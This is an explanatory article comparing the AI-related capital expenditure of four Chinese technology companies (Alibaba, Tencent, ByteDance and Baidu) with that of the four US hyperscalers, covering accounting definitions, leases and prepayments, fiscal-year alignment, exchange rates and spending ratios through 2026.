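# AI capital expenditure of Chinese technology companies compared with the US hyperscalers

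## What capital expenditure is and which figure to take from the accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as servers, buildings and land. Since 2023 the largest technology companies in China and the United States have increased their capex steeply to build data centres for artificial intelligence, and people who follow the competition between the two countries often compare the amounts.

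The comparison usually involves eight companies. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and China's largest cloud service. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Baidu started in web search and also sells cloud computing. The American companies are Microsoft (Windows, Office and the Azure cloud), Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon (online retail and Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud business) and Meta (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp). Analysts call these four hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers, though Meta has mostly built for itself.

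AI forecasters use capex as a proxy for a company's computing power. Training a large model and serving it to users takes huge numbers of accelerators, the chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies rarely publish how many they own, but the seven with listed shares do publish capex, and much of it goes on computing hardware. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reported that short-lived assets, mainly processors, took about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter to September 2026. Capex is still a rough proxy, because of the accounts themselves as well as uncertainty about chip prices.

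### One order, several totals

A hypothetical company needs servers worth 100. It buys 80 worth outright and pays the supplier in full in March, before delivery, which accountants call a prepayment. It gets the other 20 worth on a five-year finance lease, which accounting rules treat much like a purchase. All the servers arrive in April. Ignoring interest, the company repays 1 of lease principal each quarter, starting in June.

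Capex incurred counts an asset when the company acquires it, whether or not it has paid. Capex paid is the cash that left the company for such assets during the period, prepayments included. With the lease to deal with as well, the order produces these totals:

| Way of counting | First quarter | Second quarter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex incurred, with finance leases | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Capex incurred, purchases only | 0 | 80 | 80 |
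| Capex paid | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Capex paid, plus lease principal repaid | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| Capex paid, with the prepayment filed under operations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row describes the same servers. The bottom row can occur because a cash flow statement sorts payments into operating, investing and financing. If a company classifies the prepayment as operating, its capex line leaves out 80 that it has spent. When the servers arrive, the company may correct this by recording a capex payment and an equal operating inflow, and the 80 then appears in second-quarter capex.

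In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Tencent's capex incurred was RMB 81.4 billion and its capex paid was RMB 65.1 billion. According to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026), the company also made large prepayments for computing power and counted them in operating cash flow. Tencent did not give their size prominence, but it can be calculated from free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex paid (Tencent also subtracts lease and media content payments). Free cash flow was minus RMB 69.1 billion, and would have been plus RMB 16.9 billion without the prepayments. 凤凰网财经's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026) used those two numbers to calculate prepayments of about RMB 86 billion, more than either capex figure. Adding the prepayments to capex paid brings the quarter's cash outlay to about RMB 151 billion.

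It is unclear how much of that 86 billion belongs in a capex comparison. Cash paid in advance for a machine the company will own would normally count as investing, so some of the money probably buys capacity that Tencent will rent, which may never enter capex. But Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), reporting the earnings call, uses "cash capex" and "prepayments" interchangeably. Tencent's James Mitchell told analysts on that call that prepayment outflows would decline and might reverse in some quarters. A fall in cash spending could therefore have little to do with how much Tencent is building.

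Growth rates also differ between the two measures. Tencent's capex incurred rose 527% year on year, while its capex paid a little more than tripled. Most of the gap arises because Tencent incurred only RMB 12.98 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but paid RMB 20 billion, so the two growth rates start from different bases. Tiger Brokers' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* attributes that difference to suppliers typically giving Tencent 60 days to pay, which meant it was still paying for servers delivered earlier.

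Which figure to use depends on the question. Capex incurred follows deliveries, so it is the better guide to how much hardware a company has just added. The strain on a company's finances is clearer from capex paid, read alongside any prepayments. Across all seven listed companies, cash paid for property and equipment is the closest to a common measure, because some of them report no other figure prominently. It works best over a full year, when most timing differences cancel out.

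### What each company counts

Companies' headline figures often differ from that common measure. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported capex of $41 billion for the April to June quarter, including $5.6 billion of finance leases. Cash paid for property and equipment was $35.8 billion. Without the leases, the headline figure would have been $35.4 billion, so leases account for nearly all of the difference in that quarter.

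Microsoft leaves operating leases, which accountants treat as ordinary rentals, out of capex. Whether a lease counts as an operating lease depends partly on how long the company expects the asset to last. Under US rules a lease is a finance lease if, among other tests, it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean 75%. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover its whole life and now covers 60% of it, so the lease is left out of capex unless it meets another of the tests for a finance lease. Because of this change, Microsoft lowered its expected capex for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, from an earlier estimate that CFO Dive, a trade publication, gives as $190 billion. It told analysts that its investment expectations were otherwise unchanged.

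*Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, from Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2025, lists finance-leased property that cost $53.9 billion, up from $32.2 billion a year earlier. The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln* cites a securities filing in which Microsoft disclosed $329.1 billion of data centre leases that will start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. Only the leases that qualify as finance leases will count as capex.

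Meta also includes finance leases, but it counts only the principal repaid each quarter. Meta (2026) reported $31.08 billion for the same quarter, made up of $30.12 billion in purchases of property and equipment and $0.96 billion in principal repaid on finance leases. It combines the two to represent the property and equipment it needs, however it procures them. In the invented example, Microsoft's method adds 20 for the leased servers in the second quarter, while Meta's adds 1 in that quarter and spreads the other 19 over nearly five years. Meta's method therefore gives a lower figure than Microsoft's when leasing is growing quickly.

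Tencent's headline figure is capex incurred. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the second quarter lists what the figure covers, which is IT infrastructure (components and software included), data centres, land use rights, office premises and intellectual property other than media content. Land use rights are included because the state owns urban land in China, and companies buy the right to use it for a fixed term.

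In its filings, Amazon says its capex goes to technology infrastructure, mostly for Amazon Web Services, and to its fulfilment network (warehouses and delivery). Amazon sometimes quotes capex after subtracting incentives and the proceeds of asset sales, so two correct articles can give figures that differ by a few billion dollars.

| Company | Basis of the headline | What it covers | Leases |
|---|---|---|---|
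| Microsoft | Incurred | Servers, data centres, offices | Finance leases in full when they start |
| Meta | Paid | Servers, data centres, offices | Principal repaid on finance leases |
| Alphabet | Paid | Servers, data centres, offices | Left out |
| Amazon | Paid | Data centres, warehouses, delivery network | Left out |
| Tencent | Incurred | IT infrastructure, data centres, land use rights, offices, intellectual property | On a separate line |
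| Alibaba | Paid | Servers, data centres, land use rights, office campuses | Left out |
| Baidu | Paid | Servers and other equipment, buildings | Left out |

ByteDance has no row because it is private and publishes no accounts. Figures for it come from press reports of its plans or from analysts' estimates, and outsiders cannot check which definition of capital expenditure those figures are based on.

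Ratios based on capex depend on which definition a company uses. Capital intensity, which is capex divided by revenue in the same period, can be compared across countries without an exchange rate. Meta's was 51% in the second quarter of 2026, on its own definition of capex. Companies also calculate free cash flow differently. Meta subtracts lease principal to reach its $784 million for that quarter, whereas Microsoft subtracts only cash paid for property and equipment to reach $19.6 billion.

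### How much of it is AI

No company separates out all of its AI capex. Microsoft comes closest by splitting its capex into short-lived and long-lived assets. The short-lived share was half in the September quarter of 2025, about two thirds in the next three quarters and about 75% in the September quarter of 2026, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The rise probably reflects a shift towards AI hardware, but the split doesn't give an AI figure, or even a firm upper or lower limit on one, because the short-lived part includes general-purpose processors that run ordinary cloud work and the long-lived part includes the buildings that house the GPUs.

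Most published comparisons of "AI capex" therefore use total capex. This overstates AI spending wherever the total includes other things, and it understates it wherever a company rents its computing power. The balance differs from company to company:

- Amazon's total overstates the most, because of the warehouses.
- Alphabet's overstates by its offices and by the servers behind ordinary search and YouTube.
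- Meta's overstates by an amount that depends on what counts as AI. The systems that choose advertisements and videos are machine learning and run on accelerators, but a forecaster interested in large language models would leave them out.
- Microsoft's errs both ways, with non-AI cloud servers inside the figure and operating leases outside it.
- Alibaba's overstates by office campuses and by the machines that run its shops and conventional cloud.
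- Baidu's overstates by its search servers and buildings.
- Tencent's normally overstates, because of offices, land and intellectual property. In the third quarter of 2026 it very likely understated, since the prepayments for computing power were larger than the entire headline.
- ByteDance's could err either way. Press reports sometimes give a total budget and sometimes only the AI part, and setting an AI-only figure for ByteDance beside another company's total makes ByteDance look too small.

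An error of the same proportion on both sides doesn't change the ratio between US and Chinese spending. Suppose total US capex is ten times the Chinese total. If 20% of each is unrelated to AI, US AI capex is still ten times the Chinese figure. If the unrelated shares are 20% for the US and 30% for China, the ratio rises to 11.4. Reversing such a large gap would take a very large difference between the shares, but a small difference could reverse a narrow gap between two individual companies.

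Some analysts subtract capital expenditure in a year before the AI boom from the current figure and count the increase as AI spending. This is reasonable if the company's other capital spending has stayed flat. It works badly for Amazon, which was building warehouses at an unusual pace in 2021 and 2022, so those years are too high a baseline.

### Lining up the years

Six of the seven listed companies' figures would be easy to match by date if it weren't for Microsoft, and the seventh is Alibaba. The other five use the calendar year. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June and Alibaba's on 31 March, and both name the year after the one in which it ends. Calendar 2025 is therefore:

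- for Microsoft, the third and fourth quarters of fiscal 2025 plus the first and second quarters of fiscal 2026;
- for Alibaba, the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 plus the first three quarters of fiscal 2026.

For example, Microsoft's capex in 2026 was $31.9 billion in January to March, $41 billion in April to June and $45.2 billion in July to September, a total of $118.1 billion. 陆 reported that in October the company expected more than $50 billion for the last quarter and about $170 billion for the calendar year. Adding the last-quarter forecast to the first three quarters gives more than $168 billion, which is consistent with the full-year forecast.

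Comparing fiscal years without aligning them to calendar years can cause large errors because spending is growing so fast. If a company's capex grows by a factor *g* each year, moving the twelve-month window *m* months later multiplies the total by *g* to the power *m*/12. If capex doubles every year, Microsoft's fiscal 2025 total is 29% below its calendar 2025 total, because the fiscal year starts six months earlier. Alibaba's fiscal 2025 starts nine months earlier, so its total is about 40% too low. A table that lists both under "2025" therefore understates Alibaba's capex more than Microsoft's.

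Where only annual figures exist, a weighted average of two fiscal years is good enough for estimating calendar-year spending. For calendar 2025, this means adding half of Microsoft's fiscal 2025 to half of its fiscal 2026, and a quarter of Alibaba's fiscal 2025 to three quarters of its fiscal 2026. If spending doubles every year, the estimate is 4% to 6% too high.

### Checks for a published comparison

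1. Is each figure capex incurred or capex paid? If the table mixes them, trust the full years and be wary of single quarters.
2. How does it treat finance leases? A Microsoft forecast from before July 2026 is about $15 billion higher than a later one for the same plans.
3. Has anyone made large prepayments? For Tencent in 2026, look in operating cash flow as well as at the capex line.
4. Does "2025" mean the same twelve months for Microsoft and Alibaba as for everyone else?
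5. Is it total capex for every company, or total for some and an AI estimate for others?
6. Is the number a result, a company's forecast or a press report? For ByteDance it is never a published result.

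## How much Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu have spent

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about RMB 60 billion on capex in 2023 and RMB 139 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Based on press reports of its budget, ByteDance was the largest spender of the four in 2025.

| RMB billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 25 | 72 | 123 | 28 | 67.7 | 50.5 |
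| Tencent | 23.9 | 76.8 | 79 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| ByteDance | no reliable figure | 80 | 150–250 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Baidu | 11.2 | 8.1 | 13 | 3–11 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

All periods are calendar periods. Tencent's row shows capex incurred, while Alibaba's and Baidu's show capex paid. Whole numbers are approximate, and a few are estimates. NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* puts Alibaba's capex for the fiscal year to March 2026 at about RMB 126 billion. Alibaba spent RMB 70 billion of that in the June and September quarters of 2025, and the table splits the remaining 56 billion evenly between the next two quarters. Baidu's 2025 total assumes that its fourth quarter resembled the first three, and the range for its first quarter of 2026 runs from that pace to the second-quarter figure. Baidu spends too little for either assumption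 to affect the total much.

### Alibaba

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest at least RMB 380 billion ($53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent on AI and cloud in the previous decade, according to Alibaba (2025). The pledge isn't binding. In its filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, Alibaba calls the plan a forward-looking statement and accepts no duty to update it unless the law requires.

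The announcement doesn't give an exact start date for the three years. Alibaba's fiscal year starts in April, so a natural reading is April 2025 to March 2028, or twelve quarters. Alibaba has reported six of them. The last column below shows what the running total would be if Alibaba spent the RMB 380 billion evenly over the twelve quarters.

| Up to the end of | Capex since the previous row (RMB billion) | Running total | Even pace |
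|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.7 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 70.2 | 63.3 |
| March 2026 (two quarters) | 56 | 126 | 126.7 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 194 | 158.3 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 244 | 190 |

After one year Alibaba was almost exactly on schedule, and it built its lead of about RMB 54 billion entirely in the two most recent quarters. 李 reports in *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期，AI基础设施投入推高资本开支，自由现金流净流出扩大至447亿元* that capital expenditure in the June 2026 quarter was 75% higher than a year earlier. In the September quarter it was 60% higher. To reach RMB 380 billion by March 2028, Alibaba now needs to average about RMB 23 billion a quarter, less than half of what it spent in the September quarter. If it keeps spending at the September rate, it will pass the total in the June quarter of 2027, nine months early.

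This test compares Alibaba's total capex, which includes offices and e-commerce servers, with a pledge that covers only cloud and AI infrastructure. In its results for September 2025, Alibaba reported spending about RMB 120 billion of capex on AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters. That was roughly 95% of its total capex of about RMB 127 billion. Applying the same share to the RMB 244 billion gives about RMB 232 billion, which is still well ahead of an even pace. Alibaba would be behind only if the share were below 78%.

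The table could also understate Alibaba's progress towards its pledge. Alibaba pledged to "invest" but never tied that word to the capex line, so it could count leased data centres or other spending that capex leaves out.

Some of the lead reflects higher prices. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists Alibaba's reasons for the 60% increase: faster expansion of computing capacity, more expensive chip components, more CPUs (general-purpose processors) to run AI agents, and the timing of purchases. Higher component prices make a pledge in renminbi easier to meet, but the same sum buys less hardware. The timing of purchases is also a reason not to infer much from the fall from RMB 67.7 billion to RMB 50.5 billion between the two quarters.

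For about a year Alibaba's management hinted that it would spend more than the RMB 380 billion it had pledged, but chief executive Eddie Wu never replaced the pledge with a larger one. In November 2025 he said the plan seemed a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. Alibaba was then about RMB 7 billion ahead of an even spending pace, so he was talking more about demand than about money already spent. In May 2026 he again suggested the total could exceed the pledge and said almost no card in Alibaba's servers was idle, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026).

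On 19 November 2026 Wu changed direction. He told analysts that governments in every region were changing their policies on computing power, and that on a preliminary assessment Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued its remote access rule, which covers Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips abroad. But *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) also reports Wu as saying that Alibaba's heaviest spending will come in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

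These statements are compatible if the plan he may cut is larger than the original pledge, which seems likely. If Alibaba kept spending at the average of its last two quarters, about RMB 59 billion a quarter, until March 2028, its total since April 2025 would be about RMB 600 billion. Cutting that total by a third would still leave it above the pledged RMB 380 billion. The November statement is therefore a reason to lower forecasts for 2028 and later, but only weak evidence that Alibaba will miss its pledge.

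### Tencent

Tencent's spending has been much less steady. It more than tripled its capex in 2024 and spent RMB 36.6 billion, nearly half of that year's total, in the last quarter. In 2025 it spent barely more than in 2024, and its third-quarter capex dropped to RMB 13.0 billion, 24% less than a year earlier.

The fall was mostly in equipment. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes): Emphasizes AI, but Lowers Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2025) divides the quarter into RMB 12 billion of operating capex, down 18%, and RMB 1 billion of non-operating capex, down 59%. Management attributed the decline in operating capex to changes in the supply chain. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* also reported that chip supply had limited growth in mainland China. Tiger Brokers reported that Tencent told analysts it had enough GPUs for its own needs,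 but not for all the cloud customers it could have served. The low figure therefore probably reflects a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest in buying them, although a company desperate for capacity might have found other ways to get it, as Tencent did in 2026.

In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent reported capex of RMB 81.4 billion, up 527% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected RMB 55.4 billion, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). The low base makes 527% a misleading guide to future growth, but better comparisons still show very large increases. Capex in the first nine months of 2026 was RMB 166.2 billion, up 179% from RMB 59.6 billion in the same period of 2025. Tencent's third-quarter capex was 2.2 times that of the last quarter of 2024, its highest quarter before 2026.

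Tencent paid only RMB 65.1 billion of capex in that quarter because of its payment terms with suppliers. In the second quarter it paid RMB 59.3 billion, more than the RMB 52.8 billion it incurred. Over the two quarters, it incurred RMB 134 billion and paid RMB 124 billion, a difference of only about 7%.

Tencent's prepayments for computing power are harder to account for. They became significant in the second quarter, when free cash flow was minus RMB 13.8 billion but would have been plus RMB 37.6 billion without them, which implies prepayments of RMB 51.4 billion. Tencent prepaid roughly RMB 86 billion more in the third quarter, bringing the six-month total to about RMB 137 billion, slightly more than the capex it incurred in the same period. Tencent's filing places the second-quarter prepayments in operating cash flow, so they are separate from the RMB 59.3 billion of capex payments, although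 NextFin News describes them as part of that sum. Capex payments and prepayments together came to about RMB 262 billion over the two quarters.

Using that number as Tencent's capex would be a mistake. On the November 2026 earnings call, management advised analysts to look at the RMB 65 billion it had paid rather than the RMB 81 billion it had incurred, to avoid counting the same spending twice. For instance, a server paid for in June and delivered in September would count once as a prepayment and again as capex incurred. Management also attributed possible reversals of prepayments to some contracts being cancelled after circumstances changed, so some of the RMB 137 billion may never buy computing power.

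Leaving the prepayments out altogether has the opposite problem, since some of them probably pay for rented capacity. Tencent's balance sheet doesn't show how much. Its non-current prepayments, deposits and other assets rose from RMB 24.5 billion to RMB 91.2 billion in the first half of 2026, but the increase could reflect multi-year rental contracts, deposits on equipment that Tencent will own, or both. It is safest to exclude the prepayments from the annual total and show them on a separate line.

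For 2027, Tencent's James Mitchell expects cash capex to fluctuate around its current peak and then probably decline, according to Yicai Global. If that peak is the mid-2026 level of RMB 59 billion to RMB 65 billion a quarter, capex for 2027 would total roughly RMB 240 billion to RMB 260 billion. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices would stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028, so a later decline in spending need not mean that Tencent is adding less capacity. Tencent has given no upper limit on spending and no date by which it should pay for itself, 凤凰网财经 noted.

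### ByteDance

Press reports of ByteDance's budget for 2026 differ by a factor of nearly three.

The lowest figure is ByteDance's preliminary plan from late 2025 for RMB 160 billion of AI capex. On 9 May 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the company had raised the plan to more than RMB 200 billion. One of them attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips.

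Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gave a much larger figure, citing unnamed people who said that ByteDance was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's. That is about RMB 470 billion at RMB 6.7 to the dollar, roughly the rate in autumn 2026.

ByteDance may have revised its plans very quickly in May, but the two figures may also measure different things. Feng's sources compared the new budget with an earlier one for AI only, while Bloomberg's described all capital spending. Feng's figure is also a minimum ("more than") for a plan that ByteDance had adopted, while Bloomberg's is a maximum ("as much as") for one it was still discussing. For example, a final budget of RMB 300 billion would be consistent with both.

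Later reports haven't resolved the matter. NextFin News still gave RMB 200 billion in late August. In September, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) repeated the $70 billion figure and mentioned another report that AI spending could reach $100 billion in 2027 if economic and business conditions stayed good. On 12 November, *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (观点网, 2026) reported, again from unnamed people, that a plan to invest up to $70 billion was at the core of ByteDance's AI strategy. The figure was still circulating after six months, which makes it harder to dismiss as a passing idea. But the November report doesn't say which year or years the $70 billion covers, and nobody has reported how much ByteDance actually spent in the first three quarters.

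A comparison should therefore include both the RMB 200 billion and RMB 470 billion figures for ByteDance's 2026 spending, and can drop the old RMB 160 billion plan. ByteDance would probably spend less than Tencent in 2026 at the lower figure, but would spend more than Tencent and Alibaba combined at the higher one.

The 2025 figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. In January 2025 Reuters, citing two people, reported a budget of more than RMB 150 billion for that year, and in December the Financial Times, also citing unnamed people, put spending at about the same level. Bloomberg described $70 billion as "more than double" the 2025 total, which implies a total below $35 billion, or about RMB 250 billion at the 2025 rate of about RMB 7.2 to the dollar. Bloomberg's sources presumably had a 2025 figure well above RMB 150 billion in mind, because $70 billion is more than three times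 that amount and "more than double" would be an odd description. The range for 2025 is therefore RMB 150 billion to RMB 250 billion.

ByteDance's spending rises by about a third from 2025 to 2026 if both figures come from the low end of the range, and doubles in dollars if both come from the high end. Combining the low figure for 2025 with the high one for 2026 would make spending more than triple, which none of the sources reported.

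The usual figure for ByteDance's capital expenditure in 2024 is about RMB 80 billion, an estimate by the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities. It is plausible, since Tencent spent RMB 76.8 billion that year, but it doesn't come from ByteDance or from a leaked budget.

### Baidu

Baidu was the only one of the three listed companies to cut its capex in 2024, from RMB 11.2 billion to RMB 8.1 billion. Its capex rose to about RMB 13 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent RMB 11.4 billion, about three times as much as a year earlier and slightly more than in all of 2023.

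Baidu's capex fell by more than a third in the third quarter, to RMB 7.3 billion. This is weak evidence that Baidu is cutting back, because the figure was still about double that for the third quarter of 2025, and one large delivery can substantially change the quarterly total of a company Baidu's size. Baidu has nevertheless become a minor part of the Chinese total, as Tencent incurred eleven times as much capex in the same quarter.

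### Adding the four together

The four companies together spent about RMB 237 billion on capex in 2024. For 2025, the total is between RMB 365 billion and RMB 465 billion, depending on which ByteDance figure is right.

Fourth-quarter figures for 2026 are not yet available. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu each spend as much as they did in the third quarter, their combined total for the year will be about RMB 480 billion. Tencent could easily spend less, since its third-quarter spending was far higher than in its other quarters. With ByteDance included and Tencent's prepayments excluded, the total is roughly RMB 680 billion to RMB 950 billion. The growth rate is more certain than the total, which roughly doubles from 2025 to 2026 whether the low or the high ByteDance figures are used for both years.

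## How the Chinese totals compare with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

In 2025 the four US companies spent about $410 billion on capex, six to eight times as much as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu combined. On current plans, they will spend five to seven times as much in 2026. The US lead is probably shrinking as a ratio, but it is still growing quickly in dollars.

### What the four US companies have spent

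| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48.1 | 77.7 | 128.3 | 75.9 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 150 | 245 | 410 | 207 | 720–740 |

The annual figures come from the companies' own accounts, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. Microsoft's row includes finance leases, and Amazon's annual figures are net of incentives and asset sales.

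Three of the four companies have raised their spending plans since the summer. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), and the larger sum also covers robots and satellites. S&P Global (2026) put Alphabet's increase at $15 billion, from a range of $180–190 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion in October, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft lowered its plan that month, from about $175 billion to the $170 billion that 陆 reported.

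Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026 looks too low. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, so its capex was $210.7 billion. It spent roughly $39 billion of that in the last quarter of 2025 and about $172 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To stay within its plan, it would have to spend only about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, after spending $75.9 billion in the third, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year would be about $248 billion.

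Alphabet has the opposite problem, because it spent $132 billion in nine months and needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, well above its quarterly record of $51.4 billion. The two discrepancies partly cancel out, so $730 billion is a reasonable central figure for the four companies.

Some American spending on AI hardware isn't counted as capital expenditure. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet doesn't explain the rise, but it now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and hardware held for sale counts as inventory.

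### The ratio, year by year

The US total for 2025 was $410 billion, 6.3 to 8.1 times the Chinese total of RMB 365–465 billion ($51–65 billion). The Chinese total is a range because of conflicting press reports about ByteDance. The conversion uses RMB 7.2 to the dollar, roughly the average exchange rate that year. The ratios for other years use the same method.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
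| US total, $ billion | 150 | 245 | 410 | 730 |
| Chinese total, RMB billion | 60, without ByteDance | 237 | 365–465 | 680–950 |
| RMB per dollar | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Chinese total, $ billion | 8.5, without ByteDance | 33 | 51–65 | 101–142 |
| Ratio, low ByteDance case | – | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Ratio, high ByteDance case | – | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Ratio without ByteDance | 18 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
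| Dollar gap, $ billion | – | 212 | 345–359 | 588–629 |

The 2024 ratio is less certain than it looks because its only ByteDance figure is a broker's estimate. Whether the ratio rose or fell in 2025 depends on ByteDance. Without ByteDance, it clearly rose, because Tencent's spending barely grew that year.

The ratio falls from 2025 to 2026 in both cases. It would rise only if the high ByteDance figure were right for 2025 and the low one for 2026, which would mean that ByteDance cut its spending by a fifth during a boom.

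The dollar gap will keep growing for a long time even if the ratio of US to Chinese spending keeps falling. If that ratio is *R*, the gap shrinks only when the Chinese growth rate is more than *R* times the US rate. US spending is on course to grow 78% in 2026. Chinese spending will roughly double, but it would have to grow by 490% to 630% to narrow the gap.

The ratio is more useful for forecasting the relative scale of the two industries. The dollar gap matters more if the largest training runs determine who leads, since those require a very large absolute amount of hardware.

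The narrowing is clearer in the most recent quarter. The US companies spent about 17 times as much as the three listed Chinese companies in the third quarter of 2025, and about 10 times as much a year later. Tencent accounts for most of the change, so the ratio depends on how its spending is counted. The ratio is 11 using Tencent's capex paid instead of its capex incurred, and 6.7 if all its prepayments for computing power are added to capex paid. The 6.7 figure is too low if some of those prepayments are for rented capacity.

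Microsoft's leases affect the comparison less. On the cash basis that Alibaba and Baidu use, Microsoft spent $83 billion in 2025 instead of $118 billion, which lowers the 2025 ratio to between 5.8 and 7.4. Microsoft told investors that finance leases had become a smaller part of its capex in the September quarter, 财联社 reported, so the adjustment should be smaller in 2026.

### Exchange rates and local prices

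Alibaba's RMB 380 billion pledge was worth $53 billion when the company made it. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, which summarises an August 2026 report by the rating agency Moody's, lists the same pledge as $57 billion. The dollar figure is higher because the renminbi had risen from about 7.2 to the dollar to about 6.7.

The stronger renminbi also raises the Chinese totals for 2026 when they are converted to dollars. At the 2025 exchange rate, the ratio in the low ByteDance case would fall from 8.1 to 7.7 instead of to 7.2, so currency explains more than half of the narrowing. A stronger renminbi does let Chinese companies buy more hardware priced in dollars, but not more Chinese chips or more construction in Inner Mongolia. Growth rates are therefore best calculated in each company's own currency, with only the spending levels converted.

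Some people object to using market exchange rates altogether, because many things are cheaper in China. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which a broad basket of goods and services costs the same in both countries. For the Chinese economy as a whole, it is roughly RMB 3.5 to the dollar, about half the market rate. Applying it to all the 2025 capex would cut the ratio in the low ByteDance case from 8.1 to 3.9.

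That correction is much too large. PPP suits things produced and bought locally, such as construction labour and land, and Moody's found that data centre buildings and cooling cost significantly less per megawatt in China. But Nvidia doesn't sell its chips to Chinese customers at half price, and memory chips trade on a world market.

Spending on domestic accelerators is harder to compare, because Chinese companies do pay for them in renminbi. Economy-wide PPP is still a poor way to adjust their prices, since it mostly reflects the prices of things like rent, food and haircuts. The relevant measure is how much computing a chip does per renminbi, which requires data on the chip.

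It is better to apply PPP only to the local part of the spending. Alphabet plans to put about 60% of its 2026 capex into servers and 40% into data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global. If the Chinese split is similar, 40% is an upper limit for the local part, because networking and much of the electrical equipment also sell at world prices. Converting 40% of the 2025 total at PPP and the rest at the market rate gives a ratio of 5.7 in the low case. Converting 20% at PPP gives 6.7. Cheaper construction therefore narrows the gap, but most of it remains.

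### Spending as a share of revenue

Chinese companies could be spending less because they are smaller or because they put a smaller share of their revenue into equipment. Capital intensity, the ratio of capital expenditure to revenue, helps to separate these explanations.

| Capex as a share of revenue | 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36% | 54% |
| Microsoft | 39% | 49% |
| Alphabet | 23% | 40% |
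| Amazon | 18% | 38% |
| Tencent | 11% | about 38% |
| Baidu | 10% | about 23% |
| Alibaba | 12% | about 19% |

The Chinese figures for the third quarter are estimates that assume revenue grew 10% year over year at Tencent and 9% at Alibaba, and stayed flat at Baidu. An error of a few percentage points in those growth rates would barely change the results.

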